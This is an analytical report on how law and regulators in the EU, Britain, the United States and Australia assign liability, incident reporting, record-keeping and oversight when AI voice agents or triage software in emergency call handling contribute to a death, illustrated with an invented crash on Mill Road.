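In *Michael*, a woman told the police that her former partner was coming back to kill her. Staff gave the call too low a priority, and he stabbed her to death. The facts resemble those of *De Long*, except that the call handler had not promised how soon officers would come. In *Darnley*, a receptionist failed to tell a man with a head injury that a nurse would see him within 30 minutes, and he went home and collapsed. A service that replaces a receptionist with a voice agent should expect courts to apply the same rule to what the agent tells people.

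### Proving that the delay did the harm

A family that establishes a duty and a careless delay must still prove that prompt help would probably have saved the patient. In *Kent*, where this link was clearer than in most cases, the judge found that the ambulance should have arrived at least 14 minutes earlier and that this would very likely have prevented the patient's breathing from stopping.

English courts require a probability above 50%, and they do not generally award partial damages for a lost chance of survival. Let s₁ be the share of similar patients who survive with prompt help and s₀ the share who survive after the delay. Among patients who die after the delay, the proportion whom prompt help would have saved is

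(s₁ − s₀) / (1 − s₀).

In the cardiac arrest model that Lin and colleagues cite, survival is 49% with immediate treatment and 22% after a four-minute delay, so the formula gives 0.27 / 0.78, or about 35%. A family relying on those figures alone would lose, even though the delay more than halved the patient's chance of survival. If prompt treatment would save 90% of patients with the motorcyclist's injuries and late treatment 30%, the formula gives 86%, and his family would meet this requirement.

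A coroner's finding that an earlier ambulance would probably have prevented a death can help a family, but it does not bind a civil court.

### The European Union's new rules on software

In the European Union, the family could sue the software company without proving that it was careless. The European Parliament and Council's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for death, injury and certain other harm caused by defective products. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Most systems now in use therefore fall under the 1985 directive, which did not clearly cover software. Pliauskaite (2024) notes in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* that the new directive covers AI systems and software supplied as an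 online service.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, how any ability to keep learning affects the product, and, if the product is meant to prevent harm, whether it failed to do so. The family could argue that an agent on an emergency line should ask whether anyone else is hurt before it ends the call. The vendor could answer that it sold a tool for reducing duplicate calls, and that the caller would still have reached a person if she had mentioned the motorcyclist.

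The directive addresses the family's lack of access to the software in several steps:

1. The family presents enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets.
3. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, which may come to include parts of the EU AI Act.
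4. If the family still faces excessive difficulty because of technical or scientific complexity, it need only show that a defect, or its link to the death, is likely. The court then presumes the point.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. But it cannot use a contract with the city to limit what it owes the family, and it remains responsible for defects introduced by updates under its control.

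The triage script is a borderline case because the directive covers software but not information as such. The directive probably wouldn't cover a bad question printed on a card, but it could cover the same question if a program used the answer to set the priority. Courts will have to decide whether the defect lies in the medical content or in the program that applies it.

National law still governs claims that do not depend on a defective product, such as claims that a call-taker was careless, that a city employed too few staff or that an ambulance came late. It also governs any immunity a public body has. The European Commission proposed separate rules to make fault-based claims over AI easier but abandoned them in 2025. A city that develops its own voice agent may count as a manufacturer under the directive, although it could argue that it never put the agent to commercial use, which the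 directive requires for liability.

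## Who must explain and correct errors outside the courts

A court can award damages to a family, but it seldom orders anyone to rewrite a triage question or redesign a voice agent. Those corrections usually depend on regulators, coroners and the organisations that own the software. The table shows what each form of oversight can require.

| Body | Explanation | Records | Correction | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
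| Coroner (England and Wales) | Written reply | Yes, for the inquest | No | None for ignoring a report |
| Medical device regulator (Great Britain) | Yes | Yes | Can restrict or withdraw a product | Yes |
| FCC (United States) | Yes | Yes | Through rules and settlements | Yes |
| Triple Zero custodian (Australia) | Yes | Yes | Through the communications regulator | Through the communications regulator |
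| AI regulators (European Union), once the high-risk rules apply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NENA and APCO (American professional bodies) | No | No | No | No |

Most of these powers are of little use until somebody notices an error, which is a serious limitation when no human heard the call.

### Which emergency software the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, allows AI in emergency control rooms but imposes extra duties on some uses, which it classes as high-risk. Point 5(d) of its Annex III covers AI used to "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons", as quoted in the European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*. It also covers AI that dispatches emergency services, sets their priorities or triages emergency patients. The Act applies to companies that sell into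 the EU wherever they are based, including in the United States, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples:

| What the AI does | Covered by point 5(d)? |
|---|---|
| Sets the urgency of 112 calls and routes responders | Yes |
| Listens to a call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency | Yes |
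| Picks out life-threatening calls in the queue, leaving the decision to a call-taker | Yes |
| Transcribes calls and highlights keywords | No |
| Carries emergency call traffic on the network | No |

Human involvement does not change the classification, so an alert like the one tested in Copenhagen would count as high-risk even though dispatchers could ignore it. This is sensible because staff often follow advice without much checking.

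The exclusions are harder to defend. The European Commission reasons that a transcription tool helps the call-taker evaluate a call but does not evaluate it. That is reasonable when the call-taker understands the caller, but not when the tool also translates. The draft has no example of a translated emergency call. For benefit applications, the Commission's *Essential Services* exempts translation on the grounds that it does not decide the outcome. In an emergency call, however, a mistranslation of "he can't breathe" could well determine how soon an ambulance comes.

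A vendor can also claim an exemption, based on its own assessment, for software that performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The maker of a filter like the one in New Orleans might argue that asking one yes-or-no question is such a task. That argument should fail because the caller's answer determines whether the software tells her she may hang up, and the draft denies the exemption to components that materially influence a decision.

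It is less certain that voice agents on non-emergency lines are covered. The Commission looks to EU telecoms law for the meaning of "emergency call", and that law refers to someone contacting an answering centre to request emergency relief. A vendor could argue that its agent is for questions about permits and towed cars. But an agent that screens calls for emergencies in order to transfer them is classifying calls, as most of the agents described earlier do.

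Older triage scripts may fall outside the Act. Its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote, which seems to describe a fixed tree of questions. But some expert systems do count as AI, and so can software that searches for the best option, such as a program that chooses which ambulance to send. If the same badly worded question led to a death under each of two systems, the Act's duties could therefore apply to only one of them.

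### What the EU duties would mean after a death

The Act divides duties between the "provider", usually the vendor, and the "deployer", the agency that uses the system. In the invented crash on Mill Road, a voice agent told a witness she could hang up, and an injured motorcyclist died. If that happened in an EU city with all the duties in force, the sequence would be roughly this:

1. Before selling the agent, the vendor has to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the system against measures chosen in advance. A caller who has seen a second victim is a foreseeable risk. The vendor must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions.
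2. The city has to check that the system is in the EU's database, assign competent staff to oversee it and tell callers that they are subject to it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.
3. When the city identifies the death as a serious incident, it must immediately tell the vendor and then the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces product rules. Harm that the system caused indirectly counts too, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes.
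4. The vendor must report a death within 10 days of becoming aware of it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* gives 15 days for most other serious incidents and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
5. The authority has to take appropriate measures within seven days of the report, under the European Commission's *Article 73*.
6. The vendor investigates. If a change to the software could affect later analysis of the incident, the vendor must tell the authorities before making it, according to Latham & Watkins.

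If the city has reason to think the agent is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must also suspend the agent. Suspending it protects the next witness on Mill Road but puts every duplicate caller back in the queue, so the city needs enough call-takers on hand to switch the agent off safely.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system. For call filters, it may never give a warning, because no reporting deadline starts until somebody connects a death to a call. The city must monitor the filter, but the Act sets no minimum number of diverted calls for staff to review.

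The Act's rules on human oversight have a similar gap. Overseers must understand the system's limits, know about automation bias and be able to override or stop the system, but the Act does not require a person to listen to each call. An overseer could turn the agent off for later callers, but could not help a witness who had already driven away.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that high-risk AI influenced. The motorcyclist's family might not qualify, because the right belongs to a person "subject to" the decision, and the agent made its decision about the witness's call. Fines for breaching the main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, but each country decides how far to fine its own public bodies.

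### When the EU duties begin

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them less than a month before that date.

| System | Start of the duties |
|---|---|
| New system covered by point 5(d) | December 2, 2027 |
| New triage software that is high-risk under medical device law | August 2, 2028 |
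| Earlier design intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030, or sooner after a significant redesign |
| Earlier design for private operators | Only after a significant redesign |

Whether a design counts as earlier depends on when the vendor first sold or installed that model anywhere in the EU. A vendor that installs its first voice agent in November 2027 can still sell the same design to cities in 2029, and neither the vendor nor the cities need to comply until August 2030. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major changes, even though the software should improve as errors come to light.

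The regulation kept August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, on incident reporting. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a dispatch system high-risk do not start until December 2027, so there is probably nothing to report before then.

The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, confirms that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are unfinished. Without the standards, a vendor could hardly have shown compliance. Still, a city buying a voice agent this winter gets none of these protections by law and would have to write them into its contract.

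### American guidance and professional standards

The United States has no equivalent of point 5(d). The nearest federal text is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and it presumes that AI used for safety-critical functions in emergency services is high-impact. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that does not comply, unless they grant a waiver.

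The memorandum binds only federal agencies. It could apply to a dispatch centre in a national park but not to one run by San Diego County or New Orleans, and local governments answer nearly all 911 calls.

State laws do little to fill the gap. A Texas statute in force since January 2026 requires government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. This notice may prompt a caller to ask for a person, but the statute does not require the agency to keep a record or look for errors. The New York law behind the Onondaga County dispatchers' lawsuit protects public employees' work, so it could require a centre to remove a voice agent that works well and leave a dangerous one in use at a centre that has cut no jobs.

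The professional bodies NENA (the National Emergency Number Association) and APCO write the field's technical standards. Their standards are voluntary unless a state or a contract adopts them. The most useful one for investigators is i3, NENA's design for internet-based 911 networks. It requires each part of the network that handles a call to log what it did under a shared call identifier. An investigator could use these logs to follow a call from the carrier to the answering centre, even if several companies handled it.

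A joint APCO and NENA standard from 2015 recommends that centres review at least 2% of their calls. That target was reasonable for judging call-takers, who make many small mistakes that a reviewer can find, but it is too low for a call filter, whose rare misses matter most. If a filter had diverted 35,000 calls, a 2% review would cover 700. Even if reviewers found no missed emergencies among those, the true rate of missed emergencies could plausibly be as high as 1 in 233, or 150 callers.

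### Who approves changes to British triage software

The EU Act does not govern control rooms in Great Britain, where triage software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the medical device rules. NHS Pathways is registered in Class I, the lowest-risk class, for which the maker declares that its own product complies and no outside body has to approve it before use. The MHRA does not approve each new question added to the software.

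The main check on the content of Pathways is the panel from the medical royal colleges. Its members have the clinical knowledge to judge a question about skin colour, which a device inspector may not have. But the panel is part of Pathways' own governance, and a coroner who thinks it made the wrong choice can only write another letter. For MPDS, users propose changes and the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch decides on them.

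NHS safety standards also require the software's maker and the service that uses it to each keep a log of hazards and appoint a clinician to take responsibility for safety. Since June 2025, device makers in Great Britain have also had to monitor their products in use more systematically and report serious incidents to the MHRA, within 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other cases. These limits match the EU's deadlines for AI and, like them, depend on someone suspecting the software.

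Much of the dispatch chain is outside medical device law because it has no medical purpose. Software that picks the nearest ambulance probably isn't a medical device, and neither is the police agent on 101, although each could delay help to a patient.

### Whether coroners' reports lead to change

Coroners can examine any part of that chain, since they start from the death and work back. But the law sets no penalty for an organisation that fails to reply to a coroner's report, and the coroner has no power to check later whether the organisation took the action it promised. The Chief Coroner now publishes the names of organisations that have not replied.

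Researchers at King's College London studied coroners' reports on maternal deaths and found published replies to fewer than half of them. Organisations may have acted on the other reports without replying, or replied without the letter appearing online. NHS England answered most of the reports about triage described earlier. But a reply is a poor measure of change, because it may be a refusal, as it was over the phrase "a deathly colour".

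Repeated warnings are a better test of whether coroners' reports lead to changes. Coroners waited about five years for the breathing test they wanted in Pathways, so either their reports worked slowly or something else prompted the change. In other cases, NHS England offered new training or on-screen guidance without changing the question. Those promises are easier to make than a change to the question but harder to verify, because nobody outside the service can see whether thousands of call-takers now follow up an unclear answer.

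NHS England may be right to refuse some requests, but no independent body compares the arguments. In 2021 the House of Commons Justice Committee recommended an independent office to report on the issues that coroners and inquest juries raise. Such an office could have asked NHS England how many extra Category 1 calls a question about blue lips would create. Wiltshire could not make NHS England produce that estimate once her inquest was over.

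### Making one body responsible for the whole call

Two governments have considered putting one organisation in charge of emergency calls across all the companies that carry them. In November 2014, a month after reporting on the Colorado routing fault, the FCC proposed new rules for governing 911. Companies would have had to give notice of major changes to their 911 networks, and new suppliers would have had to certify that they could do the job. The companies that deliver calls to answering centres would also have become coordinators, who would monitor the network and tell everyone else what was wrong during an outage.

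That might have helped in April 2014, when CenturyLink and Intrado lost time on an unrelated fault in Oregon. But the coordinator would have been a phone company with a commercial interest in how people explained the outage, and its contracts with suppliers would have limited how much of their systems it could see.

The coordinator role did not become a rule, but the FCC later adopted a narrower duty. Since April 2025, phone companies have had to warn affected answering centres within 30 minutes of discovering an outage. If this duty had applied in 2014, and the first reports of trouble at 12:58 a.m. had counted as discovery, the centres would have heard by 1:28 a.m., about an hour and a half before CenturyLink's emails. It would not have helped during the first hour, when calls were failing and no alarm had sounded.

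An Australian review of the 2023 Optus outage recommended a Triple Zero custodian to oversee the whole emergency call system, and Parliament gave the custodian legal powers in late 2025, after a second outage. The custodian is part of the federal communications department and can require phone companies to supply information. The communications regulator still handles enforcement.

A public custodian has no network of its own to defend, which is an advantage over the American proposal. However, it cannot repair network faults, and it can warn others only about those it learns of. In September 2025 Optus itself did not understand for most of a day that emergency calls were failing, so a custodian who relied on its reports would not have known either. The office therefore needs a live feed of failed calls as well as the right to ask questions afterwards.

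Both reforms concentrate on getting the call through, and neither covers the whole path from caller to ambulance. In a network report, a call counts as successfully delivered once it reaches a voice agent, regardless of what the agent then tells the caller.

### Where responsibility divides

After a failed call, each organisation controls one part of the system and usually cannot see the others.

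| Organisation | What it can correct | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Script owner | Questions, codes and guidance | What callers said, unless a service reports it |
| Vendor | The software and its tests | What happened to the patient |
| Agency | Settings, staffing and training | How the software reached its result, and calls that never arrived |
| Carrier | Routing and location data | Anything after it delivers the call |

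Under the EU Act, an agency that uses a general-purpose voice agent for a high-risk purpose can become its provider, with all the vendor's duties. The 2026 amendments then require the original vendor to hand over technical documents, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A city that buys a cheap customer-service agent and connects it to 112 could therefore be legally responsible for software it has no right to inspect.

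Which regulator supervises an AI agent also depends on who built the agent and the general-purpose model underneath it. If one company made both, the EU's AI Office supervises that company. If a start-up built its agent on another firm's model, the national authority supervises the start-up. The two companies then need a written agreement on the information and technical access the start-up will get, and an investigator should ask for that agreement early.

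### Records of a call that nobody heard

To work out why a filter turned a caller away, an investigator would need at least these records:

| Record | Likely holder | Rule that requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Route and location of the call | Carrier and 911 network supplier | NENA's i3 standard, where adopted |
| Audio of the caller and the agent | Agency or vendor | Local retention rules |
| What the software heard and decided | Vendor or agency | EU AI Act logs, for at least six months |
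| Software version, test results and known risks | Vendor | EU AI Act technical documents, for ten years |
| Matching radius, wording and other settings that day | Agency or vendor | No specific rule |
| Open incidents and free call-takers at that moment | Agency | English services must make a CAD entry for every call, but need not record who was free |
| Later calls, ambulance records and hospital findings | Several bodies | Each body's own record rules, none of which links them to the filtered call |

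The EU rule on logs, set out in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to allow "the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help identify risks and support monitoring by the vendor and the agency. The rule doesn't mention audio. A log might show that the software registered "yes" at 14:06 and matched the call to Mill Road, which would satisfy an engineer checking the matching rule, but it would not show that the witness had started to say something else.

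The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short. Roman Barr died in December 2023, and the coroner reported in 2026. If a voice agent had handled one of his family's calls under that rule, the agency could have deleted the log by the summer of 2024. A service that expects an inquest would normally keep all its records, but if the voice agent filtered the call, the service may not know it has a relevant record.

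An agency can solve much of this through its contract. It can require the vendor to keep the audio, the transcript and the settings in use that day together under the CAD incident number, store them for several years and give the agency its own copy.
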